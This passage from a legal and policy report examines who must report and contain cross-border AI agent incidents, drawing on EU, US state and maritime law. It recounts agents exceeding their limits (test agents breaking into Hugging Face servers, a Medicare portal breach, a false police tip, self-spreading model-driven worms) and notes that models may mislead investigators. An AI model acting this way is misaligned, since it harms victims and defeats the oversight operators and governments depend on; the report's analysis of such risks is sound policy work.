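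Their definition is much broader than the states'. Hoefer explains that a "control incident" occurs when an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do and breaches the limits its operator set to keep it on task and under human supervision. An event can qualify even if nobody outside the company is harmed. Companies can also share near misses with the three agencies, which are events that made a control incident reasonably foreseeable or imminent.

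The Hugging Face break-in clearly qualifies, since OpenAI meant to keep those agents off the open internet. The Medicare breach is less certain. OpenAI had given agents in that research environment live internet access, so the agent didn't escape any containment when it visited the portal. The breach would count if OpenAI had a policy against entering other people's systems. Defining an incident by the operator's own restrictions is odd, because the fewer restrictions an operator sets, the fewer of its agents' actions count as incidents.

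The White House accord with six AI companies concerns safeguards and audits, so it does not fill the gap. All the reporting channels Hoefer describes lead to federal officials, who would then have to decide whether to call another government.

Dempsey, in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, includes bills in Congress in the "policy and regulatory whirlwind" that followed the break-ins, but none has yet created a federal duty to report. State laws already let California and New York accept compliance with a federal rule in place of their own, if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict. New York would still require companies to send it a copy of each report when they submit it to the federal government, but California could accept a federal rule that did not require companies to send it any reports.

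### What companies have promised

When OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident in early September, it promised a disclosure framework and said the industry should already have agreed on standards. The Next Web asked whether the framework would cover misbehaviour that does no damage. Jason Kwon later promised to notify affected parties immediately, which offers victims more than any of the four laws does.

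Anthropic reported the visa applications to the government. In another case, its model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and the police heard about the problem in early October, so nearly all of the delay came before anyone at the company knew. A promise to report incidents within days of discovering them does little good if discovery takes two months.

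*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, also calls for notifying the right people in a timely way. The Forum's members agree on the principle, but a company can still decide which incidents to disclose, as OpenAI did with the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

State law could make some of these promises enforceable. California and New York require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that includes how they respond to critical safety incidents. In New York, a developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. If OpenAI promised in its framework to warn every victim within a day, New York's Attorney General could probably sue if it failed to. But a company's lawyers may advise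 it to promise less as a result.

### Proposals for a wider duty

GovAI's brief, written by Zaheed Kara, makes seven recommendations. The first two would change what companies report, by adding near misses and incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use. These two would bring in most of the known cases from 2026. The brief also recommends:

- independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
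- more reliable ways to tell whose agent was responsible;
- rules on which data developers must preserve;
- trials of "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give companies some legal protection if they report early and candidly;
- plans to fix the failures, with checks that the company has carried them out and shared the lessons with the rest of the industry.

Of the seven, better attribution would have helped Hugging Face most, since it spent several days not knowing whose agents had attacked it. But none of them is a duty to warn the victim. The brief is mainly about learning from incidents, which a regulator can do even from a report that arrives weeks after the damage.

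Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in dangerous fields and security failures, even when they cause no harm. They also want regulators to be able to update the rules and demand details. To limit the burden, a company could send a simple notice first and a full account once it had dealt with the incident.

One suggestion is that events like the Hugging Face break-in may allow more relaxed reporting timelines, so that the reporting company's engineers can concentrate on stopping the damage. That is reasonable for a report to a regulator, but the victim's engineers are also trying to stop the damage and need to be told quickly. A law could keep a long deadline for the full report and set a very short one for telling the victim.

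Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, object to using the amount of computing power used in training to decide who must report. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm that adapted as it copied itself from device to device. Such models could fall well below the American threshold. Matias and Zhang would instead base the duty to report on how autonomous an agent is, where it runs and what tools it has, and would extend it to everyone in the chain from developer to user. This would include operators, who have been left out so far, but also many small businesses unfamiliar with the AI Office.

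### The case against

A broad reporting duty could overwhelm the people who receive the reports. Dempsey cites one account of tens of thousands of similar incidents. If each blocked request counted as a near miss, a state emergency agency would need a large staff just to read the reports. The EU code offers a sensible compromise, under which companies report individual or aggregate data on near misses only where they seem connected to a serious incident. That limits the number of reports, but a series of near misses with no serious incident never reaches the AI Office.

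Companies may also look less carefully for incidents they would have to report. California already requires large developers to send the state summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company has a reason to assess less when its reporting duty depends on an assessment and the law sets no minimum standard for that assessment. Matias and Zhang think the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. This is probably the most serious objection, and a broader definition would strengthen it unless the law also required companies to monitor their agents.

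Hoefer points out that a candid report could also help a plaintiff or prosecutor, since it may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. The Commission has tried to reassure companies that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the facts in it would be just as damaging. California exempts these reports from public records requests, which protects trade secrets but also keeps the reports from foreign victims.

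None of this is a strong argument against telling the victim. A short message saying that an agent entered a particular server on a particular date reveals little about how the model works. It does expose the company to a claim for damages, but that is a poor reason to leave the victim uninformed.

### Whether anyone must warn the victim

None of the four laws requires an AI agent's operator or developer to warn a foreign victim, or requires the government that receives a report to pass it on, though a few rules come close.

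Under the EU duty, an American company must report to a foreign public body. If its agent broke into a German hospital, the words "as appropriate" could require the company to report to a German authority as well. Countries outside the EU depend on the Commission choosing to share what it learns. Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows but does not require the Commission to share confidential information with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements.

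The 24-hour rule in the American state laws may require developers to notify foreign authorities. If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an "appropriate" authority, such as a police or public safety agency with jurisdiction. The wording does not limit this to American agencies, so if an agent disabled a hospital in Toronto, the appropriate authority would arguably be in Canada. But the rule applies only once the incident meets the narrow definition of a critical safety incident, and the hospital would already know about the problem by then.

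Data-breach law instead puts the reporting duty on the victim of a break-in. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the organisation responsible for personal data must report a breach to its regulator and, if the risk to people is high, tell those people too. A company that processes data on another's behalf must tell its client about a breach, so an operator handling a hospital's records under contract would have to warn the hospital. It would have no such duty if its agent had broken into the hospital's systems.

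European cybersecurity law comes closest to requiring governments to report incidents to each other. The NIS2 directive requires organisations in important sectors to report significant incidents to their national authority. If an incident concerns two or more member states, the authority must inform the others affected. This could work well for an agent that breaks into hospitals in France and Belgium. But reporting depends on a victim noticing the break-in, and the duty to inform other governments doesn't extend to countries outside the EU, such as Australia or Canada.

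The home state may also have a duty of due diligence under general international law, which requires it to take reasonable steps to stop its territory being used to harm other states. A government that knew of a continuing attack and said nothing would have trouble showing that it had taken such steps. But the duty sets no deadline or form for notifying other states, and it applies only once the government knows about the attack.

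Information can travel more easily in the other direction. Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center has a portal where the public can confidentially report critical safety incidents, and SB 53 does not restrict it to Californians. New York will require large developers to name three contacts to answer inquiries from its new office "or other governmental entities". An Australian agency might qualify, and would at least know whom to contact.

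Legislators could close the main gap with a short amendment requiring the developer, or the operator if it is a different company, to tell the owner of any system its agent has entered without permission. Companies are already expected to identify the victim under the EU code, so they would need to find out little more. An American state that required companies to notify foreign governments might conflict with the federal government's control of foreign affairs, but requiring them to notify the system's owner seems much less likely to do so.

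## Who may stop the agent, and what the law of ships suggests

While OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face could shut them out, but only OpenAI could end the test runs. In a cross-border incident, the power to block an agent and the power to stop it are likewise divided between countries.

### Five ways to stop an agent

The table sets out the main means of containment. What a government "can order" depends on its national law.

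| Measure | Operator | Home state | Host state | Affected state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halting the agent's runs | Yes, in every country at once | Can order the operator to do it | Can have servers on its territory switched off | Can only ask |
| Revoking credentials | Yes, for its own accounts | Can order the operator to stop using stolen ones | Can order local services to cancel those they issued | Yes, for those its own organisations issued |
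| Suspending cloud accounts | Can close its own | Can order cloud companies based there | Can order cloud companies with servers there | Can only ask, unless the cloud company does business there |
| Blocking traffic | Can cut its agents off from the internet | Can order local networks to block it | Can order local networks to block it | Yes, at its own networks and websites |
| Isolating the victim's systems | No | No | No | Yes, usually through the system's owner |

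A company needs no special law to end its own agents' runs or unplug its own servers. A cloud company can usually suspend a customer under its contract, since its terms normally forbid attacks on others. A government needs legal authority, such as a court order, a police power to seize equipment, or a regulator's power to give orders to the companies it supervises. A duty to report incidents doesn't provide that authority, so a country could have a good reporting law and still have no quick way to make an operator end a run.

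Halting the runs is the best of the five because it stops every copy at the source, but it requires knowing whose agents they are. The others work without that knowledge but have more drawbacks. Isolating a hospital's computers protects them from the agent but also cuts off the doctors who use them. Blocking traffic can harm bystanders. The agents that tried to attack Library and Archives Canada came through a Portuguese web archive, and blocking the archive would have cut off its ordinary readers too. Revoking credentials only helps if the victim knows which ones the agent took.

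### Reaching into another country's computers

Suppose country C's cyber agency finds that the agent attacking a hospital in C is running on a server in country B. The agency may be able to enter that server and stop the agent. But C's police could not enter B's territory to seize the server, and entering it remotely raises much the same objection.

Lawyers disagree about how strict the rule is. *Sovereignty in the Age of Cyber* sets out one view, that sovereignty itself forbids a state from doing almost anything on another state's territory that breaks local law, unless the other state consents. Unauthorised access to a computer is a crime in most countries, so on this view C's agency would break international law even if it did no damage. Others doubt that sovereignty is a separate rule of this kind. The dispute matters because most cyber operations fall short of the use of force and fall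 outside the older ban on intervening in another state's affairs.

If entering the server is unlawful, C needs an excuse. One possible excuse is a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that a state takes to make another state stop breaking international law. CCDCOE's *State investigates and responds to cyber operations against private actors*, a hypothetical case from a NATO-accredited research centre, describes a state whose banks and companies are under attack. The state enters foreign networks without consent and only then discovers that another state's military was involved in some of the attacks.

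With an AI agent, there may be no such evidence. Nobody directed OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. If the victim had been Canadian, Canada would therefore have had trouble identifying any breach of international law by the United States, except perhaps a failure of due diligence.

The plea of necessity fits better because it doesn't require a wrongdoer. A state can rely on it only if the act was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and did not seriously impair an essential interest of another state. A state that contributed to the danger cannot use it. *The Plea of Necessity* (Arimatsu and Schmitt, 2021) calls it an often overlooked response to hostile cyber operations. *The Plea of Necessity in Cyber Emergencies* (Lahmann) says that more states now accept that it applies to cyber emergencies, but that several questions remain open, including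 what "only way" means and when a state has contributed to the danger.

Both questions would come up quickly. Services Australia could have taken its portal offline, so entering a foreign server would hardly have been the only way to protect it. A hospital with patients on connected equipment has a stronger case, although a strict lawyer might say that it could still disconnect. It is also unclear whether the state would have contributed to the danger if the agent got in through a flaw that a public hospital had known about for months. The law does not yet answer these questions well enough for an official who has to decide overnight whether to act.

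### Permission in advance

Roberto Baldoni, who founded and led Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency, wants governments to settle some of these questions before an emergency. His proposal, published by CEPA, a Washington think tank, builds on a White House memorandum that lets vetted American companies carry out specified online surveillance of foreign criminal groups. The government must approve each operation in writing.

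For AI agents, Baldoni would have governments define in advance when a company may intervene and what it may do. On systems it controls, a provider could take narrow, reversible steps, such as revoking access, isolating resources, suspending the agent or putting a system into safe mode. Public authorities would take over if containing the incident required more than that. He also expects defenders to use their own AI agents, because people are too slow. He would authorise those agents in advance to block connections, revoke credentials, isolate systems and redirect traffic. Entering an adversary's or a third country's infrastructure would always need government authorisation.

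The first part looks modest, since companies can generally already stop agents on their own systems. It would still help a cloud company that has an hour to decide whether to cut off a large customer and fears a lawsuit if it is wrong. The limit to reversible steps is also sensible, because a company can restore a suspended account the next morning, while deleting a server may destroy the evidence.

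Permission to enter a third country's systems is a harder problem. If the American government authorises a company to enter a server in Brazil, Brazil has still not consented. The authorisation may even make matters worse, because international law can treat a private security firm's operation as the state's own when the firm acts on the state's instructions. *Sovereignty, Intervention, and Autonomous Cyber Capabilities* explains this rule. A defensive agent that crossed a border by mistake would also cause a new incident, and the agent's operator might be a government. Baldoni wants the United States and its European allies to agree on compatible rules for containment, which could address consent among those countries but not elsewhere.

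### What a flag state must do

Several countries may have a claim to deal with the same ship, as they may with an AI agent. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea divides responsibility among them, and has had to provide for cases where the flag state, the country where the ship is registered, does its part badly.

The convention requires a ship to sail under the flag of one state only. On the high seas, which belong to no country, that state normally has exclusive authority over the ship. In return, the state must keep a register of its ships, have a qualified surveyor examine each one before registration and at intervals afterwards, and make sure that the master and officers are qualified. If another state has clear grounds to believe that the flag state is not controlling a ship, it can report the facts to the flag state, which must investigate.

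The pollution rules in Part XII of the convention, *Protection and Preservation of the Marine Environment*, go further. The flag state must keep a ship from sailing until it meets international standards, and must enforce those standards wherever the ship goes. When any state alleges a violation in writing, the flag state must investigate, bring proceedings if there is enough evidence, and promptly tell the complaining state what action it has taken.

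If the United States had owed the same duties for OpenAI's agents, American officials would have had to examine the company's test arrangements before the agents ran, and could have delayed a test until its monitoring was adequate. After the Medicare breach, Australia could have complained in writing to the US government, which would have had to investigate and reply, so Australia would not have had to depend on OpenAI's cooperation.

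### Inspection and detention in port

A ship eventually has to enter a port, where another state can check the flag state's work. Under the pollution rules, inspectors must begin with the ship's certificates. They may look further only if the papers are missing or insufficient, or if there are clear grounds to believe that the ship doesn't match them. If the ship is unseaworthy and threatens the marine environment, the port state must, as far as practicable, stop it from sailing, though it may let the ship go to the nearest suitable repair yard.

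The port state may not hold a ship longer than the investigation requires or discriminate against particular flags, and it must promptly tell the flag state what it has done. If its measures are unlawful or go beyond what was reasonably necessary, it is liable for the loss.

The best recent figures come from Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026), the annual report of an arrangement under which European countries and Canada coordinate ship inspections. In 2025 their officers carried out 16,474 inspections and found faults in 9,879 of them, or three in five. They detained ships 688 times, or in 4.18% of inspections, so most inspections that found faults did not lead to detention. They also banned ships from the region's ports 19 times.

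Flags differ much more than the average suggests. These figures cover 2023 to 2025, with the percentages worked out from the report's counts.

| Flag | Inspections | Detentions | Rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
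| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 28.8% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

Inspectors choose ships partly by risk, so the rates do not describe each country's whole fleet. But the gap between about one in 76 inspections for Norway and one in three for Cameroon is too wide for that to explain. The lists also affect which ships count as low-risk. A ship can qualify only if its flag state is on the white list and has shown proof of an audit by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency.

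Something similar would be useful for AI agents. If countries pooled their records of incidents by operator and home state, a cloud company or a government website could be more cautious with traffic from countries that supervise their operators poorly. For now, such records would be misleading because OpenAI's incidents are much better documented than other operators'.

### Coastal states and the duty to warn

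A coastal state's powers over ships that pass its shores without calling at a port grow as the ship gets closer and the damage gets worse. Within its territorial sea, the strip of water nearest the coast, the state may inspect a ship if there are clear grounds to believe the ship broke pollution rules while passing through, and may detain it if the evidence warrants it.

Further out, in the exclusive economic zone that can stretch 200 nautical miles from the coast, it has to go in steps:

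1. If there are clear grounds to believe that a ship broke the pollution rules in the zone, the coastal state may ask for its identity, its port of registry, and its last and next ports.
2. If the violation caused a substantial discharge that causes or threatens significant pollution, and the ship refuses to answer or gives an account that is plainly false, it may go on board and inspect.
3. If there is clear objective evidence of a discharge that causes or threatens major damage to the coast or its resources, it may detain the ship.

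These steps suit a host state whose networks only carry an agent's traffic. It could first ask the operator what the agent is and where it is running, then examine the traffic if it gets no credible reply, and block it if there is evidence of serious damage. But this process can be too slow for an agent. A tanker takes hours to cross the zone, which gives the state time to act, while an agent can finish its work before the state has contacted the operator.

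Under the same part of the convention, a state that learns that pollution has damaged the sea, or is about to, must immediately notify the other states it thinks likely to suffer and the relevant international organizations. This duty applies whether or not the ship is its own. A similar duty for AI agents would avoid an argument about which country should give the warning while nobody knows who the operator is, but it would still depend on a government knowing about the incident.

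### The Torrey Canyon

On 18 March 1967 the tanker Torrey Canyon, carrying about 120,000 tons of crude oil to Wales, ran onto the Seven Stones reef off Cornwall. *Ships that Changed the Law*, by the Australian judge Rares (2017), describes the accident's connections to many countries. The ship belonged to a Bermudian company with an American part-owner, flew Liberia's flag, had an Italian captain and crew, and was on charter to British Petroleum. The wreck lay outside British territorial waters.

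The British government let a Dutch salvage team try to refloat the ship on the spring tides, but it broke up over Easter. On 28 March British aircraft began bombing the wreck to burn the oil. About a quarter of the bombs missed, and high tides put out the first day's fire. A week later, Prime Minister Harold Wilson told Parliament that the wreck's position "did not and has not deterred us". He added that neither the law nor the risk of claims had ever held the government back, and called for urgent changes to international law (Hansard, 1967).

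Governments agreed on such a change within three years. Under the *International Convention Relating to Intervention on the High Seas* (1969), a coastal state may take the measures on the high seas that it needs to deal with a grave and imminent danger of oil pollution after an accident. It has to meet these conditions:

- It consults the other affected states first, particularly the flag state, and tells the owners and others whose interests are at stake.
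- It may skip the consultation in cases of extreme urgency.
- Its measures are proportionate to the actual or threatened damage, and end once they have achieved their purpose.
- It reports what it has done without delay.
- It pays compensation for damage from anything it did beyond what was reasonably necessary.

To judge proportionality, the coastal state weighs the likelihood and scale of damage without intervention, the chance that its measures will work, and the damage they might cause. It can also consult independent experts from a list prepared in advance. The IMO notes that a 1973 protocol extended the right to intervene to cover other dangerous substances, mainly chemicals. The Law of the Sea Convention later preserved that right.

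Most of this would make a good set of rules for stopping somebody else's agent. The list of experts would be especially easy to copy, since a government with no AI specialists on duty could call one from the list. Britain's experience also shows why governments should keep a careful record when they intervene. When a landholder claimed damages, the shipowner's lawyers replied that the British bombing had released most of the oil. According to Rares, almost all of it had leaked before the first bomb fell. An agent's operator could likewise blame a victim's government for the damage after that government shut down a server, so officials should copy the server's contents and logs first if there is time.

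But the right of intervention covers only waters outside any state's territory. The internet has no equivalent of those waters, because nearly every server is in some country and under that country's law. Entering a server in Brazil is closer to bombing a tanker in a Brazilian harbour, which the 1969 convention doesn't allow. Host states would have to consent to such entry in an AI treaty, and close allies might do so for a short list of reversible measures. Other states would be more likely to accept a duty to act themselves, for example by disconnecting a server within a few hours of a justified request. Port states already have a similar duty to investigate a suspected illegal discharge, as far as practicable, when another state requests it.

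### How well the roles fit

The home state's position is fairly similar to the flag state's, but the home state can intervene more easily. It can telephone the operator, which can end the agent's runs in every country from one office, while a flag state may have no patrol boat within a thousand miles of its ship.

When an agent runs on servers in a host state, that state resembles a port state because it can reach, preserve and disconnect the machines. An affected state can do the same to computers the agent has entered, which gives it some of a port state's powers. Before the agent arrives, however, the affected state is more like a coastal state as a tanker approaches, and it can do little beyond asking questions and protecting its own systems.

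The comparison with ships has several weaknesses. The first is that agents have no register. Registration works for ships because they are large and expensive and stay in service for decades. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents during one round of testing, and many agents may exist only until they finish a task, so registering each one would be pointless. It would make more sense to register operators and the arrangements they use to supervise large groups of agents. The convention leaves out ships too small for the international rules, and an AI register could similarly leave out a student running one agent on a laptop.

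Agents can also run in several places at once. Detaining a ship stops the whole vessel and costs its owner money every day it stays in port. If a host state had disconnected one server during the Hugging Face attack, hundreds of other agents could have carried on elsewhere. Losing a few copies also costs an operator almost nothing. Countries could apply more pressure with an equivalent of the Paris MoU's ban, refusing the operator's services until it fixes the problem. A ban also punishes the operator's customers, so it suits repeated failures better than a first accident.

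An agent's traffic crosses borders without stopping at a port. The Paris MoU report describes a similar problem in shipping, where substandard ships pass through members' coastal waters without calling at their ports and so escape the regular inspections. But an agent always has to run on a computer somewhere. Large models need specialised chips, which are mostly in data centres, so a data centre is the nearest thing to a port that a powerful agent cannot avoid. Governments could require data centres to answer a verified emergency request at any hour. Smaller models that fit on an ordinary computer would escape this check.

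It would be a mistake for an AI treaty to copy maritime law's exemption for government ships. The convention's pollution rules don't apply to warships or other government ships on non-commercial service, and states need only make these ships comply as far as is reasonable. A similar exemption in an AI treaty would leave out the UK's AI Security Institute, even though its research system took unsanctioned actions on the internet. An exemption for military agents may be necessary for any agreement, but it need not cover a public body that tests commercial models.

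### Flags of convenience and lax countries

Shipowners can choose where to register their ships, and many choose a flag of convenience, a register that accepts foreign owners and often offers lower taxes and lighter rules. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho (2025), in *From ‘Flags of Convenience’ to ‘Flags of Deceit’*, puts more than 70% of the world's merchant fleet, by carrying capacity, under such flags.

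Attempts to limit the practice through law have had little success. The Law of the Sea Convention requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state but doesn't define one. In a 1999 case about the tanker Saiga, Guinea argued that it need not recognise the ship's registration in Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, because that country had no real authority over the owner or operator. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea rejected the argument, holding that the requirement exists to make flag states carry out their duties and does not give other states grounds to challenge a registration. A state that suspects poor control can report it to the flag state.

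Cavalcanti de Mello Filho thinks the worry about small registers was partly misplaced. The Marshall Islands runs a respected one with limited resources, using offices in a few major cities, private inspection companies and the threat of striking a bad ship off the register. Its detention rate in port inspections is below the regional average, which supports his view. He is more concerned about "flags of deceit", countries that knowingly shelter the ageing tankers that carry sanctioned oil. The insurer Allianz estimates that there are about 600 such tankers, some 17% of the world's total. He argues that a state unwilling to control its ships should lose the right to claim exclusive authority over them. Other states could then refuse to recognise its flag for that purpose, though the ship would keep its nationality. He accepts that proving unwillingness may be difficult.

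An AI company could choose its home state for similar reasons, by setting up a subsidiary in a country with no reporting law and running its agents from there. None of the publicly documented cases from 2026 seems to involve this. OpenAI, for example, is a Californian company that has tested its agents from California. An operator that depends on scarce chips and highly paid engineers can't move as easily as a shipowner can change flags, but a small company that rents servers by the hour could move in an afternoon.

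The distinction between unable and unwilling would be useful here too. A small country that lacks AI specialists may still answer calls and order an operator to stop, and others should help it. A country that ignores repeated warnings is unwilling, and maritime law already treats such states less generously. A flag state can normally take over a pollution case that another state brings over something its ship did beyond that other state's territorial sea, but it can lose this right if it has repeatedly failed to enforce the rules.

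Other states would also have some leverage over the operator itself. After the Torrey Canyon sank, Britain could not easily sue the Bermudian company that owned it. Britain's lawyers waited until a sister ship, the Lake Palourde, entered Singapore harbour in July 1967, then fixed an arrest warrant to its mast. An operator in a lax country probably has customers, bank accounts or rented servers elsewhere, and courts in those places could reach them. Court action would discourage carelessness, but it takes months, so it would not stop an agent already inside a hospital's computers.

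### Agents with no operator to call

A ship is stateless, meaning it has no flag state, if it flies the flag of a country that never registered it or of a fraudulent register. On the high seas, any country's warship may board such a ship to check its status, and Cavalcanti de Mello Filho adds that any state may enforce its own laws against it.

The closest equivalent is an agent built on a downloadable model and run by someone nobody can identify. The model's developer cannot switch the agent off because it no longer controls the copies, and there is no known home state to ask. Matias and Zhang cite research from June 2026 on self-spreading programs driven by such models. This research suggests that a future incident could continue with nobody directing it.

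An agent without a known operator still runs on a machine in a particular country, so letting every country stop it anywhere could infringe that country's sovereignty. Boarding a stateless ship on the high seas does not raise this problem. The machine may also belong to another victim. A hospital in Spain would be rightly angry if a foreign agency erased its server because an agent had been using it to attack others.

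Stopping the agent therefore falls to host and affected states. Each would have to find and disconnect the machines running it on its territory, while victims cancelled stolen credentials and fixed the flaws the agent was using. Sites that distribute the model could stop offering it, but this wouldn't affect copies already downloaded. The agent could keep running in a country with few specialists, so other countries would have a selfish reason to send help.

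An emergency rule can be simpler when the agent's operator is unknown, because there is nobody to consult and so no need for an exception in urgent cases. A host state could authorise its internet and cloud companies in advance to cut off a machine for a short period once a trusted cyber agency confirms that an unidentified agent is attacking from it. The machine's owner would need a quick way to object, and compensation if the agency was wrong.

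### Could agents carry identification?

If registering every agent is impractical, agents could still identify their operators. An operator would register once and receive a digital key. Its agents would sign their requests with that key, and any website could check the signature against a public list. The website's owner would then know whom to contact, though not what the agent was doing.

If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had used such a signature, the company might have known at once whose they were. A signature is also much harder to forge than the "oai" tag on the requests to the US Department of Education's website.

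The strongest objection is that identification works best on agents that cause the least trouble. OpenAI did not intend its test agents to have open access to the internet, so it might never have given them a signature for use there. No one can rely on the agent to identify itself honestly, either. Matias and Zhang warn that models trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards them for good results, have an incentive to mislead testers and investigators. The operator's network would therefore have to add the signature to outgoing traffic, whether or not the agent cooperated. If the agent found another way out, its traffic would be unsigned.

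Intermediaries cause a similar problem. When agents sent requests through the Portuguese archive, the Canadian website would have seen the archive's identity. The archive would have to pass on the original signature, and a small public service may lack the money or staff to do this. Shipping has not solved forgery either, despite centuries of flags and papers. The Paris MoU report lists false flags and fraudulent certificates among the problems that most need global cooperation.

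Identification could also harm people who have done nothing wrong. Someone whose agent books medical appointments may not want every website to recognise it. A signature that names only the company would protect most customers, but a person who runs an agent on a home computer is also its operator, so the signature would name that person. Large websites might use the scheme to turn away agents from competitors or small developers. A rule could limit these harms by showing websites only that a signature is valid and having the register disclose the operator's name after a reported incident.

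The scheme would also have to handle many operators. By early 2026, according to Matias and Zhang, developers had deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools, and about half of the downloaded ones were designed to work in unconstrained environments. The scheme could reasonably start with companies that run thousands of agents at once, since they can afford the system and their mistakes spread furthest. Websites could then set stricter requirements for unsigned agents, much as navies may stop a ship that shows no flag. They would need to be careful, because an unsigned agent can look much like a person using a web browser.

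## Taking in, sending home and cleaning up

Stopping an agent does not undo what it did. The passwords it stole may still work, its files may still be on the victim's server, and the operator may hold copies of the victim's data in another country. No treaty assigns this clean-up to anyone. Governments have dealt with infected ships and illegal waste shipments for much longer, and they have argued about who must take them in, who must take them back, and who pays.

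### The voyage of the MV Hondius

The MV Hondius, a Dutch-flagged cruise ship owned by Oceanwide Expeditions, left Ushuaia, Argentina, on 1 April 2026 for Antarctica and the remote islands of the South Atlantic. It carried 147 people from 23 countries, according to Daily FT's *WHO monitors Hantavirus outbreak, says global risk remains low* (2026).

A passenger fell ill on 6 April and died on 11 April. Health Policy Watch's *Experts Call for Review of Global Outbreak Response* reports that the captain told the others the man had died of underlying conditions and they were not at risk. The man's partner left the ship at Saint Helena, a British island, and took a commercial flight to Johannesburg. She had mild symptoms, got worse, and died in hospital on 26 April, according to the Spanish Ministry of Health's *Informe de situación Brote hantavirus Andes en crucero* (2026). More than two dozen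 people had left the ship at Saint Helena.

South African scientists then found hantavirus in a British passenger who was in hospital there. The United Kingdom notified the WHO on 2 May, the day a third passenger died. By 5 May, laboratories had confirmed the Andes virus, the only hantavirus known to spread between people.

The ship was now off Praia, the capital of Cabo Verde, an island state near West Africa. The authorities sent a medical team aboard but refused to let the ship dock, which the health ministry said was to "protect the Cape Verdean population" (MercoPress, 2026). A WHO officer, two Dutch doctors and an expert from the EU's disease control agency also boarded, examined everyone and confined the passengers to their cabins. Two medical flights took two confirmed patients to the Netherlands and a high-risk contact to Germany.

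Spain was reluctant to take the ship at first. On 5 May its health ministry suggested evacuating the sick and their close contacts from Cabo Verde, and saw no clinical reason for the ship to stop in the Canary Islands if that happened, according to Zol FM. The WHO asked Spain to take the ship anyway. A day later the health minister, Mónica García, announced that the ship would sail to the port of Granadilla in Tenerife, according to La Moncloa (2026), the Spanish prime minister's office.

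Fernando Clavijo, president of the Canary Islands, objected that the decision had no technical basis, according to Reuters' *Regional leader of Spain's Canary Islands rejects hantavirus-hit cruise docking there* (2026). He also complained that ministers had not shown him Cabo Verde's refusal or the WHO's request, La Voz de Lanzarote reported.

The dispute peaked on 9 May, the day before the ship arrived. Maturana (2026) reports in *Spain's political clash that almost blocked hantavirus ship from Canary Islands* that Clavijo wanted Spain to fly out waiting passengers on a military aircraft that, he said, could hold 210 people and was due to leave with 14. When three ministers gave him no satisfactory answer, he announced that he would tell the port authority not to let the ship anchor. An hour and a half later, the national shipping directorate ordered the port to receive it. The order cited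 the chance of worsening weather and the need for medical assistance on board. The second reason is a little odd, because García said the passengers had no symptoms.

The ship anchored at about 6.30 the next morning. Launches took the passengers ashore, grouped by nationality and carrying one small bag each, and buses took them to their planes. All the passengers and most of the crew had left by the evening of 11 May. The ship then sailed for Rotterdam with 25 crew members, a Dutch doctor and a Dutch nurse.

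| Who | What they did | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Notified the WHO and sent a plane for its nationals | IHR duty to notify; no international duty to send the plane |
| Cabo Verde | Refused docking, but sent doctors and allowed evacuations | IHR Article 28, if the port was not equipped |
| Spain | Received the ship and ran the transfer to the airport | IHR Article 28, after a WHO request |
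| Canary Islands government | Objected and threatened to block anchoring | No role of its own under the IHR |
| Netherlands, as flag state and final port | Coordinated help, arranged three flights and checked the ship's cleaning | No clear duty to fly people home; IHR Article 27 on cleaning in port |
| Countries of nationality | Sent planes or used others' flights, then monitored the returning passengers | National law and custom; WHO advice on monitoring |
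| Oceanwide Expeditions | Helped arrange the evacuation and hired a cleaning firm | National law, which IHR Article 24 tells states to apply to shipping companies |
| WHO | Asked Spain to take the ship, alerted countries and sent experts | IHR, which let it request and advise |
| European Union | Supplied transport, including a Norwegian air ambulance | EU Civil Protection Mechanism |

### What a port must do under the IHR

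Under Article 28 of WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)*, a country may not stop a ship from calling at a port for public health reasons. It also may not refuse "free pratique", the permission to land people, unload cargo and take on supplies, though it may inspect and disinfect the ship first. A port not equipped for the necessary health measures may send the ship on, at the ship's own risk, to the nearest suitable port available, unless the ship has an operational problem that would make the journey unsafe.

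Article 43 allows stricter measures on the same conditions as travel restrictions. The country must also respect the travellers' dignity, which includes arranging food, accommodation and medical treatment for those in quarantine.

Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the WHO's head, described the rules more simply. The day before the ship arrived, he wrote in an open letter, *Message by the WHO Director-General to the people of Tenerife* (Tedros, 2026), that "the nearest port with sufficient medical capacity must be identified". On 12 May he told reporters that countries able to manage the risk safely must not leave people stranded at sea.

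Both statements fit the purpose of the rules, but Article 28 has no such wording. It forbids most refusals but makes an exception for unequipped ports. It doesn't mention medical capacity or give the WHO the power to choose a port, so the WHO could only ask Spain. The result is probably the same for a port as capable as Tenerife, which could not have claimed to be unequipped.

Lawyers writing for Think Global Health believe Cabo Verde's refusal probably fell within the exception, because the country's health system is small. The government's stated reason, protecting the population, is weaker, since any port could give it. Article 28 also doesn't specify who decides whether a port is equipped, and equipment can be brought in from elsewhere. Granadilla is an industrial port with no facilities for landing passengers, according to La Moncloa's *The Government meets with the countries involved*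 (2026), but passengers still landed there with launches, buses and a great deal of help.

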